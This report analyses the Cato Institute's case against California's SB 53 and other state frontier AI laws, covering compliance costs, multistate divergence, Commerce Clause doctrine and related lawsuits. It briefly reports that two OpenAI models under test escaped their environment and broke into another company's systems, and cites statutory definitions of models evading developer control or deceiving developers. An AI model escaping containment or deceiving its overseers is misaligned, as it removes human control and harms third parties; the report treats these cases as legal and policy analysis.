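# The Cato Institute's case against California's SB 53 and state frontier AI laws

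## What SB 53 requires and what Cato has published

The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank in Washington, founded in 1977. It describes its principles as "individual liberty, limited government, free markets, and peace" (Cato Institute, 2026 news release). Most of its case against state AI laws comes from Jennifer Huddleston, a lawyer and senior fellow in technology policy. She studies emerging technology and the law, especially the administrative state (Cato Institute, *Jennifer Huddleston* profile). She argues that states should not regulate how companies develop AI models, because the models cross state lines and a company would have to satisfy every state's rules. If the country needs rules, she wants Congress to write limited rules that override the state laws.

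California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is an obvious test of that position. It was the first state law aimed specifically at advanced AI systems (Tran 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*).

### The law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). It is a successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom convened a working group on frontier models after the veto to craft a new policy framework, and Wiener's second bill relied mainly on disclosure.

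SB 53 covers developers of AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and most of its requirements fall on those with high revenue. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including those used for later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is considered large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. California's Department of Technology must report every year, starting by January 2027, on whether these definitions still fit the technology, but changing them requires a new vote of the legislature.

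The act deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines by both the scale of the harm and how it comes about. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, summarises the thresholds slightly differently, as 50 or more people injured or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user. It might also, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition does not cover a biased hiring tool, even one that rejects many applicants.

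A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the dangers of models used only in-house. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. California prescribes the topics but leaves the content largely to the company, which sets its own risk thresholds. The state can penalise the company for not keeping to the thresholds it has published.

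Every frontier developer, regardless of size, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report need only include the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must describe what it removed and why. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, also lists regular reporting to the state among the main duties. Under the statute, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its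 models, by default every three months.

Frontier developers must report what the act calls critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. When an incident puts people in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt, the developer has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The office may accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the public gets an anonymised yearly summary, beginning in 2027.

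SB 53's definition of an incident mattered within the law's first year. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. Under the statute, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its own developer to get around safeguards can count without anyone being hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI system that breaks into a company's network and injures nobody could easily meet none of these definitions.

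The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a violation of the act or about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an internal channel for raising these concerns anonymously and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover legal fees.

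The enacted text of SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. Secondary accounts disagree about the penalties. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives a maximum of US$10 million for repeated violations, which probably comes from an earlier draft of the bill. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only a large frontier developer can incur it. For a company just over the revenue threshold for large developers, the maximum is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue per violation. Smaller frontier developers have reporting duties but face no civil penalty under this part of the act.

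SB 53 also calls for a public computing cluster, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists alongside the safety duties. The law gives the state no power to approve a model before release or to order one shut down. Moses (2026) likewise observes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no rule in California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

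That could change. Moses notes that on 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in the companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that how California carries out the existing law also has consequences outside the state. When Newsom signed the bill, he described it as a blueprint for other states.

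### Cato's texts

On 12 June 2025, Huddleston published "Preventing the Patchwork Promotes Innovation" on Cato's blog. The post supported a moratorium, a federal ban on states enforcing their own AI laws for a set period. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium, which failed in the Senate. "Patchwork" is Cato's word for differing state rules that a company operating nationwide must satisfy. The post predates SB 53 in its present form, because in June the bill was still about whistleblowers and the computing cluster, and Wiener added the transparency duties in July.

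Huddleston next addressed the subject in *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information*, filed on 12 September 2025. The Justice Department and the National Economic Council, which advises the president, had asked the public which state laws significantly harm the national economy or interstate commerce. Much of her response covers data privacy, where states have been legislating for longer and she could cite estimates of compliance costs. She wrote less about AI. She said state regulation of AI models could raise the cost of the technology and might "prevent certain developments entirely". Her lead example was Colorado's AI law, which the state had recently delayed, partly because of its cost. She added that New York, California and Texas "have considered such legislation as well".

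Her California citation is to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. SB 53 was still pending on the day she filed. The Assembly committee had taken it up on 11 September, and the legislature passed it on the 13th. Her other two citations also have minor problems. The Texas bill she cites had already been signed by the governor in June. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a frontier-model bill much closer to SB 53 than the New York bill in her footnote. These problems don't make her sentence false, since California did consider SB 1047, but they affect how much of the filing a reader can apply to SB 53.

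The two California bills have quite different requirements. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required developers to put a safety protocol in place before training began, build in the means to shut a model down, and submit their safeguards to outside audit before release. It would also have created a new state board to oversee frontier models and prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The objection that a state law might keep a product off the market applies straightforwardly to such a bill. Huddleston gives a related warning that a patchwork could derail lifesaving applications, citing an R Street Institute commentary from September 2024, when Newsom had not yet decided on SB 1047.

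A longer Cato Institute post on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, followed in late 2025. The author mentions a draft executive order on state AI laws that was circulating but seemed unlikely to be issued. Bullock (2025) records in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* that the draft leaked on 19 November. President Trump signed an order on 11 December, so the post dates from the weeks between. The author is almost certainly Huddleston, who refers back to what "I discussed in June".

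By then SB 53 had been law for about two months. Huddleston counted more than 160 state AI laws in the post and named one, Colorado's, which she called "model-level" regulation and "particularly problematic". The "model-level" label describes SB 53 much better than it describes Colorado's law, which targets discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and applies to the businesses that use those systems as well as those that build them.

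Huddleston also described in the post what she would leave to the states. They could protect civil liberties when their own agencies use AI, and update existing law to permit a use of AI or to make clear that using AI does not excuse an offence. They could also reform energy policy, which would help AI only incidentally, and continue to enforce laws that apply whether or not anyone used AI, such as those against fraud and discrimination. She worried about even measures favourable to AI if fifty states each adopted their own version. If states created sandboxes, which relax the rules so that companies can test AI products, companies would still have to seek approval in each state unless the states recognised one another's decisions.

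After Trump signed the December order, a shorter Cato Institute post, again evidently by Huddleston, called it "a positive step" but expressed reservations about how long an executive order lasts and about the order's instructions to the Federal Trade Commission. The post named no state AI law.

In autumn 2026 Cato turned to bills in Congress, and Juan Londoño took over the byline. On 9 October, Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, reviewed Senator Cantwell's federal framework for frontier AI and asked for a single statute that overrides state law. On 13 November, after the midterm elections, Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, urged the incoming members to pass light-touch legislation. Neither post's opening summary mentions a state law by name.

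No Cato statement found for this report addresses SB 53 by name. The closest match is an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, in which Frazier and Rozenshtein (2025) discussed the law two days after Newsom signed it. The episode could easily be mistaken for Cato's work because Kevin Frazier's biography beside it now lists a Cato fellowship. But Cato did not announce that appointment until 6 February 2026, and the podcast belongs to Lawfare, a legal publication.

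Cato's view of SB 53 therefore has to be inferred, though some of Huddleston's argument clearly applies. She objects to state laws on "model development, computing power, and other general aspects of AI", and SB 53 covers developers based on the computing power they used to develop a model. It fits none of the exceptions she would allow. Other parts of her argument apply less well. Her worst case is one state's law keeping a product off the market nationwide, but California cannot use SB 53 to block a release. She also recommends relying on generally applicable laws, giving fraud and discrimination as examples, but a law against fraud does not require a company to disclose, before something goes wrong, how it tests whether a model could help with biological weapons.

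## Whether state AI rules hold back innovation

Cato's economic argument begins with a company that offers one product nationwide. Each state that passes an AI law gives the company more rules to read and more forms to file, and may require it to build or test the product differently. Huddleston gives the example of data privacy, where a small business with a website can fall under a distant state's law if enough of that state's residents use the site. She puts the added compliance cost at tens of thousands of dollars.

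Such a cost is roughly the same for businesses of any size, so it burdens small ones most. A $50,000 bill is 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500,000 a year, but only 0.01% for one that earns $500 million. Some small businesses will give up on the product, leaving the large ones with fewer competitors.

Huddleston adds that rules become outdated: "Law and regulation are static while technology and its applications are dynamic." She is warning about federal regulation, but the point applies at least as well to fifty state legislatures, each of which would have to keep its own law up to date.

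The last step concerns products that never reach the public. A company that dislikes one state's rule can make a special version for that state, follow the rule everywhere, or stay out of the state. If a separate version costs too much, the rule can affect customers in every other state, and in the worst case the company withholds the product nationwide. A Cato Institute policy analysis argues generally that state experiments can "bubble over" and cause disruption beyond the state's borders, though it also concedes that not all regulation halts innovation. Huddleston's filing says that state rules limit the availability of products, but gives no example of a company withholding one nationwide to avoid a single state's law.

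### What the privacy figures measure

Huddleston supports the argument with two estimates of the cost of privacy laws. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, projected in January 2022 that the patchwork of state privacy laws would cost the economy a total of more than $1 trillion by 2032. California's own analysis of its privacy law found that initial compliance, a one-off cost, could exceed $55 billion.

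Both totals are large mainly because privacy laws reach so many businesses. Shops, clinics and app developers all hold personal data, and a moderate cost for each adds up to billions. SB 53's heavier duties apply to a handful of companies. Even if the law covered fifty, each would have to spend $1.1 billion preparing to comply for the total to reach California's $55 billion.

Business groups have more recent figures, with the same limitation. Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projected cost of over half a billion dollars for a rule on algorithms from California's privacy regulator. The Chamber also reports that 65 percent of small businesses are concerned about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. Their concern is a reason to take Cato's general argument seriously, but very few small businesses will ever train a frontier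 model. Londoño likewise appeals to "experience with other digital technologies" when he calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". That experience is relevant to SB 53 only to the extent that frontier AI laws resemble privacy laws, and frontier AI laws cover far fewer businesses.

### A law for a few very large companies

The best reply to Cato is that SB 53 spares small firms its main duties, which start at $500 million in annual revenue, and requires little of large ones that they weren't already doing. Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that Anthropic supported the bill because it would formalise processes that Anthropic and other AI companies already follow. Senator Wiener’s office likewise said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". The law also lets a developer put its transparency report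 inside a model card or system card, the technical document that AI companies commonly publish with a new model.

If that is right, the added burden is the difference between what companies did voluntarily and what they must do now. That may be small for Anthropic, but it would be larger for a developer that had no such processes. Anthropic had a commercial reason to want its competitors held to them. It warned that without the law, companies might have an incentive to put growth ahead of safety. A legal duty is also more burdensome than a voluntary practice, because a company can no longer quietly drop a safeguard.

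OpenAI was much more pessimistic in 2025, warning lawmakers that they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. That law seemed simply to require considering environmental harm, but it led to long court battles that delayed construction. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because private parties bring many CEQA lawsuits, while only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalty. An analyst for the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". That is a fair description of a disclosure law, and the paperwork burdens a company even if its models never hurt anyone.

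The legislature had already removed some of the more expensive provisions. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments intended to meet opponents' concerns dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and exempted models below the computing threshold. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it further.

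Cato's point about static rules is stronger. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer four years from now could match today's frontier model with an eighth of the computing power, and the new model would fall well below SB 53's threshold. The fixed threshold will also cover more models as companies spend more on training. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively benign models.

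An earlier version of SB 53 addressed this by letting the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The legislature removed that power, again to meet opponents' concerns. Huddleston wants rules that keep up with technology, but she also warns against giving agencies broad authority over a general-purpose technology. These Cato principles conflict, because a legislature that withholds such authority will find it harder to keep its rules current.

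Disclosure rules go out of date more slowly than technical ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. SB 53 doesn't tell companies which tests to run, so new tests don't make the law obsolete, though its threshold will become outdated.

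### Copying the idea and changing the details

In *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar praises SB 53's incident reporting, whistleblower protections and flexible approach to safety frameworks, but objects to enacting them at the state level. Omaar argues that SB 53 could have been genuine, if imperfect, progress as a federal law, but does more harm than good as a state law because other states will "imitate the idea but not clone the details". Companies would then have to comply with several laws addressing the same problem. Although California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, those companies also operate in other states and would still face those states' laws.

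Omaar goes further and says that state action on this subject harms innovation "by definition". That is too strong, because the harm in the argument comes from differences between laws, and its size depends on how different they turn out to be.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian organisation like Cato, views SB 53 more favourably. It calls the law a better first step than SB 1047 and approves of its use of disclosure instead of technical mandates or approval before release. It worries that, over time, quarterly summaries could become a formality, particularly when nothing has changed since the last one, and that states could adopt different definitions. When the foundation was writing, New York's bill would have covered some models based on what they cost to build, and a Michigan bill would have used only spending, not computing power. The foundation suggested that states keep their definitions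 aligned by following the same national and international standards, and thought SB 53 might serve as the model.

Despite this approval, Reason Foundation also published *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation*, which takes much the same position as Cato. The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, put New York's RAISE Act on its list of the ten worst state AI policies. Market-oriented groups generally prefer national rules but disagree about how much harm a narrow state law does in the meantime.

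The states' definitions have so far been more alike than Omaar expected. New York amended its law to match California's a few months after Newsom signed SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as the third built on the same template. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the definitions, requirements and enforcement of the three laws nearly identical. Connecticut has gone less far, adopting similar whistleblower protections with the same computing and revenue thresholds.

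The details have diverged, though, as Omaar predicted. The law firms Wilson Sonsini (2026) and Cooley (2026) describe the main differences for a large developer.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
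| Registration-style disclosures and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Duties a federal standard could replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, safety framework and audit |

### One incident in three states

Suppose that in 2028 a large developer discovers that someone has stolen the weights of a frontier model and used them to injure people. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It must report to New York, and to both the emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois, within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. The Illinois deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred,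 while California's runs from discovery, so the developer's lawyers will need to work out both dates.

California asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company that has prepared reports for New York and Illinois by Thursday will already have most of this information and could file in California the same day. In practice, the different deadlines mean the company loses the 12 extra days California would have given it to investigate. That raises the chance of an early mistake, though California accepts an amended report later.

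The company would also send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to three state agencies every three months, or twelve filings a year. It could send the same document to any agencies that accept the same schedule and form. The duplication is real, but it seems unlikely to determine whether a company with more than $500 million in revenue builds a model.

The Illinois audit is a heavier duty, and the other two states have nothing like it. Each year the company must give an outside auditor access to the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor then reports on whether the company substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Because a safety framework has to explain how the company responds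 to incidents, the auditor could well examine how it handled the theft. Cooley warns that such reports may become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. The audit could therefore cost the company much more than the auditor's fee.

A developer could respond by adopting the strictest version of each rule by default. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* expects many frontier companies to comply with the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. They would avoid running three separate compliance systems, but the strictest state would determine how much they all spend.

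Federal rules could remove some of the overlap. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that each of the three laws lets a state agency accept a federal standard that is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then satisfies the matching state duty, but breaks state law if it fails to meet it. These clauses cover only federal standards, so they don't let the report filed in New York count in California.

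A startup with 30 employees that sells legal software running on another company's model has trained no frontier model, so it files nothing under the frontier developer rules in any of the three states and doesn't need an auditor. In California, a startup that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million mainly has to produce the short transparency report and report incidents. Cato's strongest point about privacy law, that small businesses suffer most, applies least to these frontier developer rules.

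State frontier AI laws could still hurt small firms indirectly. If compliance slowed large developers or raised their prices, every business that rents their models would be affected. This is plausible, but showing it would require separate evidence, such as a price rise or a postponed release that a developer attributed to one of these laws.

### The law's first year

SB 53's first year has produced better evidence of gaps in the law than of its burden on developers. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Pho reported that, according to the state, the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. An amendment made to satisfy opponents had limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. That amendment eased the law's demands on developers and helps explain why OpenAI had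 no duty to tell California about the break-in, though the company disclosed it anyway.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, described it as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the act. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation as well, but only for behaviour that could get past another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

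OpenAI had compared this kind of law to CEQA but was now asking for more of it. Its position had begun to change before the break-in. MultiState reported in the spring that OpenAI had endorsed the shared state framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI backed the Illinois bill, including its audit provisions.

This counts against the idea that SB 53 is severely burdening the companies it covers, since they would know. It is weaker evidence about innovation in general, because a large company can afford to comply with rules that a future competitor might struggle with. OpenAI also made its August request a few weeks after an embarrassing security failure. And it favours one framework shared by many states, which doesn't mean it would support any law a state might pass. A defender of Cato's position could reasonably say that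 OpenAI wants uniform rules too and has found a different way to get them.

In a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues value the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. They want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also say that early choices, such as how detailed a safety framework must be, will shape the system for years, so a developer's eventual compliance costs are still partly undecided. Their sympathy for the law is unsurprising, since one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the working group whose recommendations SB 53 implements.

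Ziosi and colleagues note that AI made striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after the law passed. Those advances rule out the most drastic predictions about the law's effects, but they don't show whether progress would have been slightly faster without it.

Neither the Carnegie report's summary nor the critiques by Omaar and the Reason Foundation give a measured compliance cost for SB 53 or identify a product that a company delayed or withheld because of it. Huddleston's filing predates the law. Companies rarely publish their legal bills and may cancel a product without announcing it, so some costs could easily have gone unrecorded. The first year was also a poor test of the patchwork argument, because California's was the only one of the three laws in force for most of it. Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does New York's, according to The Paypers'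 *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A large developer will not have to comply with all three laws until then.

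## Whether one state may set rules for a national market

Huddleston also argues that states shouldn't be the ones to write these rules. A company might design a model in San Francisco, train it in a Texas data centre and sell it to customers in Ohio. When California regulates how the company develops the model, its rule affects people in Texas and Ohio who can't vote in California. The Cato Institute post on preemption describes AI as "almost always a matter of interstate, not intrastate, commerce". In her 2025 filing, Huddleston says she would leave some matters to the states, including government procurement and police use of AI.

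### What Cato claims about the Constitution

Part of Huddleston's argument is that Congress can and should set national rules for AI. Few lawyers would dispute that it can. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew even to feed his own animals, and the market for AI models is far more obviously interstate. Whether Congress should act is a policy question, and someone could agree with Huddleston about it and still think SB 53 is lawful.

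The other part is the suggestion that state laws on AI development already raise constitutional problems, even though Congress hasn't overridden them. The suggestion matters more for SB 53 because, if it is right, a court could strike down the law without waiting for Congress.

Cato's texts offer only limited support for this second claim. The post on preemption says that state laws on model development and computing power "raise serious interstate commerce concerns", and Huddleston's filing concludes that such policies are "best and constitutionally handled at a federal level". Neither text names the doctrine a court would apply, discusses a case about it or predicts that a particular AI law would fall. The filing's section on existing preemption covers only online speech, where Huddleston argues that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users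 post, already overrides state rules. On AI, she asks Congress to act, which she would have less need to do if she thought state AI laws were plainly unconstitutional. The later post also acknowledges that Justice Department lawsuits would not change the overall landscape unless the courts ruled for the government.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) go further in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, arguing that the Constitution prevents states from placing excessive burdens on interstate commerce, and that Congress's inaction doesn't authorise states to fill the gap with sweeping AI laws. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in the answer. Their point about inaction is weaker than it sounds, because states don't need Congress's permission to legislate. States regulate food, toys and furniture that companies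 sell nationwide, and those laws stand until Congress overrides them or a court finds them unconstitutional.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The limit on state laws that affect trade is usually the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that this also limits the states, even where Congress has left its power unused, or "dormant".

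The doctrine mainly bars states from discriminating against out-of-state business. A state can't tax wine from other states and exempt its own, for example, and courts nearly always strike down such laws. SB 53 doesn't discriminate in this way. Its thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, and a developer in Seattle has the same duties as one in San Francisco. Many of the companies it burdens are Californian, which gives them influence over the legislature. Opponents of SB 53 used that influence to win some amendments to the bill.

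Huddleston's objection is closer to a different theory, that a state law is invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. The Supreme Court considered this theory in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork unless the farmer gave breeding pigs enough room to turn around. The state imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would have to rebuild most of the pens. The producers argued for an almost automatic rule against state laws that control business elsewhere, and all nine justices rejected it.

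That is a serious difficulty for any constitutional version of Cato's argument. Showing that SB 53 affects a company's work in Texas is not enough to invalidate the law. Scholars already had some doubts about the theory, as Frazier, who now holds a Cato fellowship, noted in written testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute asked Congress, in testimony to the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, to ensure that state AI mandates don't reach beyond state borders. Congress could do that by statute, whatever the courts think of the theory.

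*Ross* left open some challenges to laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who has trained a large enough model, wherever they are. A developer with no office, staff or customers in California would therefore have a better case than Anthropic or OpenAI, but probably few, if any, large developers fit that description.

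### Weighing burdens against benefits

A law that treats everyone alike can still fail the test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona before shipping them, although the company already had a packing plant just across the border in California. A new plant would have cost about $200,000, and Arizona mainly wanted good fruit to carry its name. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower.

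The pork producers lost on this test too, but much more narrowly. Five justices rejected the challenge without agreeing on why. Four thought the producers hadn't plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Three, including two of those four, thought judges couldn't weigh an economic cost against a moral objection to cruelty. The four dissenters would have let the case continue. In all, six justices wanted to keep this kind of weighing and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, so a challenger with good evidence could still win.

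A challenge to SB 53 would start with compliance costs, but those do not automatically count as a burden on commerce legally. The Court has said that the clause protects the interstate market rather than particular companies. A law that raises every developer's legal bills without changing what anyone can sell across state lines is therefore hard to challenge. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also found that the state frontier AI bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice, which makes a heavy burden harder to show.

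California can cite physical safety as a benefit of SB 53, since the law deals with catastrophic risk. Courts are used to treating safety as a legitimate local interest, and it is easier to weigh than the pork law's moral purpose. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a further aim of building the evidence needed for future regulation. A challenger could reply that much of this benefit is speculative or goes to the whole country, when *Pike* counts local benefits, and that the reporting rules missed the OpenAI break-in. These criticisms are reasonable, but the challenger would have to show that the burden *clearly* exceeds the benefit, which is hard to do without measuring the burden.

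The patchwork argument has some support in older cases about transport. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards, while Arkansas required straight ones. A truck driving between the two states could not comply with both laws at once, and the Court struck down the Illinois rule. If one state required a developer to publish something that another state made it keep secret, the developer could make a similar argument. The current laws in California, New York and Illinois don't conflict in that way, because a company can comply with all three. In *Ross*, the Court also treated trucks and trains as something of a special case, so a challenger would have to explain why AI models should be treated the same way.

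### Pigs and models

Pork differs from AI models in an important way that favours Cato. A farmer who has 1,000 sows and sells a tenth of the pork in California can, in principle, build larger pens for 100 sows and leave the other 900 where they are. The producers in *Ross* said this was unrealistic, because packers cut up each pig and sell the parts in several states, so farmers would have to raise many more pigs to California's standard. But at least some producers could have raised their pigs for California separately.

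A developer can't train only part of a model to meet California's rules, because a training run produces one set of weights, and repeating a frontier run for a single state would be extremely expensive. If California made developers remove certain material from their training data, customers in Ohio would get the altered model too. The developer could filter the model's answers for Californians or stop serving them, but neither would avoid a law that applied to the training itself. *Ross* doesn't fully settle a case like this, because so many justices took the pork producers' burden seriously.

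SB 53, however, lets developers decide how to train their models. A company can publish its safety framework and a transparency report, send California its summaries, and then sell the same model in Ohio that it would have sold without the law. People in Ohio can read the published documents too, but this doesn't keep any product out of the state. The objection that one state is setting rules for a national market would have applied much better to SB 1047, which could have kept some models from being sold.

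The duty to follow the published framework complicates this. If a company writes that it will not release a model until it has fixed a certain weakness, California can penalise it for releasing the model early, and a delay would affect customers everywhere. The law also requires summaries about models used only in-house, perhaps in a data centre in another state. So SB 53 has some influence on conduct outside California. But the company writes the commitment itself and can revise it. A challenger would have to argue that California is controlling the national market by holding a company to its own promise, which seems difficult.

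### The lawsuits so far

The Trump administration has been more willing than Cato to say that state AI laws are unconstitutional. The Attorney General set up an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, as the president had ordered in December 2025. Its founding memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), makes challenging state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy its "sole responsibility". The first ground the memo lists is that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The department announced a separate task force in November to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

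The Justice Department didn't use the commerce argument when it went to court over Colorado's law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued the state on 9 April 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including one under the Commerce Clause. The United States joined the case on 24 April, and the Justice Department (2026) announced a claim under the Equal Protection Clause, objecting that the law made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups but exempted discrimination meant to advance diversity. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, note that the government's complaint doesn't mention the law's interstate effects.

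Procedure may explain the choice. The judge admitted the government under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives it a right to join equal protection cases that the Attorney General certifies as important, but no such right for Commerce Clause claims. Colorado's law was also an unusual target because it was the only state AI law that the December order singled out, as Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order also required the Commerce Department to publish a list of onerous state laws by 11 March, but Cooper and colleagues found no public list by late April.

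The Colorado case has not produced a ruling on any of these claims. On 27 April a magistrate judge ordered the state not to enforce the law against alleged violations until 14 days after a decision on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The parties had agreed to this pause, though McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* says in its headline that the court blocked enforcement. In May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, based mainly on notice to consumers, that takes effect on 1 January 2027. xAI must file its request within 28 days of the state's final rules. The rules were still in draft on 26 October, when Crenshaw (2026) asked for changes in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

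According to Cooper and colleagues, Colorado's governor and its attorney general, the defendant in the case, had complained that a patchwork of state laws makes it harder to build a strong technology sector. The official defending the law had therefore accepted part of Huddleston's policy argument.

xAI also sued Minnesota in July over its ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment claims. The Justice Department supported xAI with a filing that called Minnesota's definition of intimate body parts broader than the federal one. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) quotes its warning against state measures that "hinder American national and economic security". The judge refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, and did not discuss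 whether the law was constitutional. xAI has appealed.

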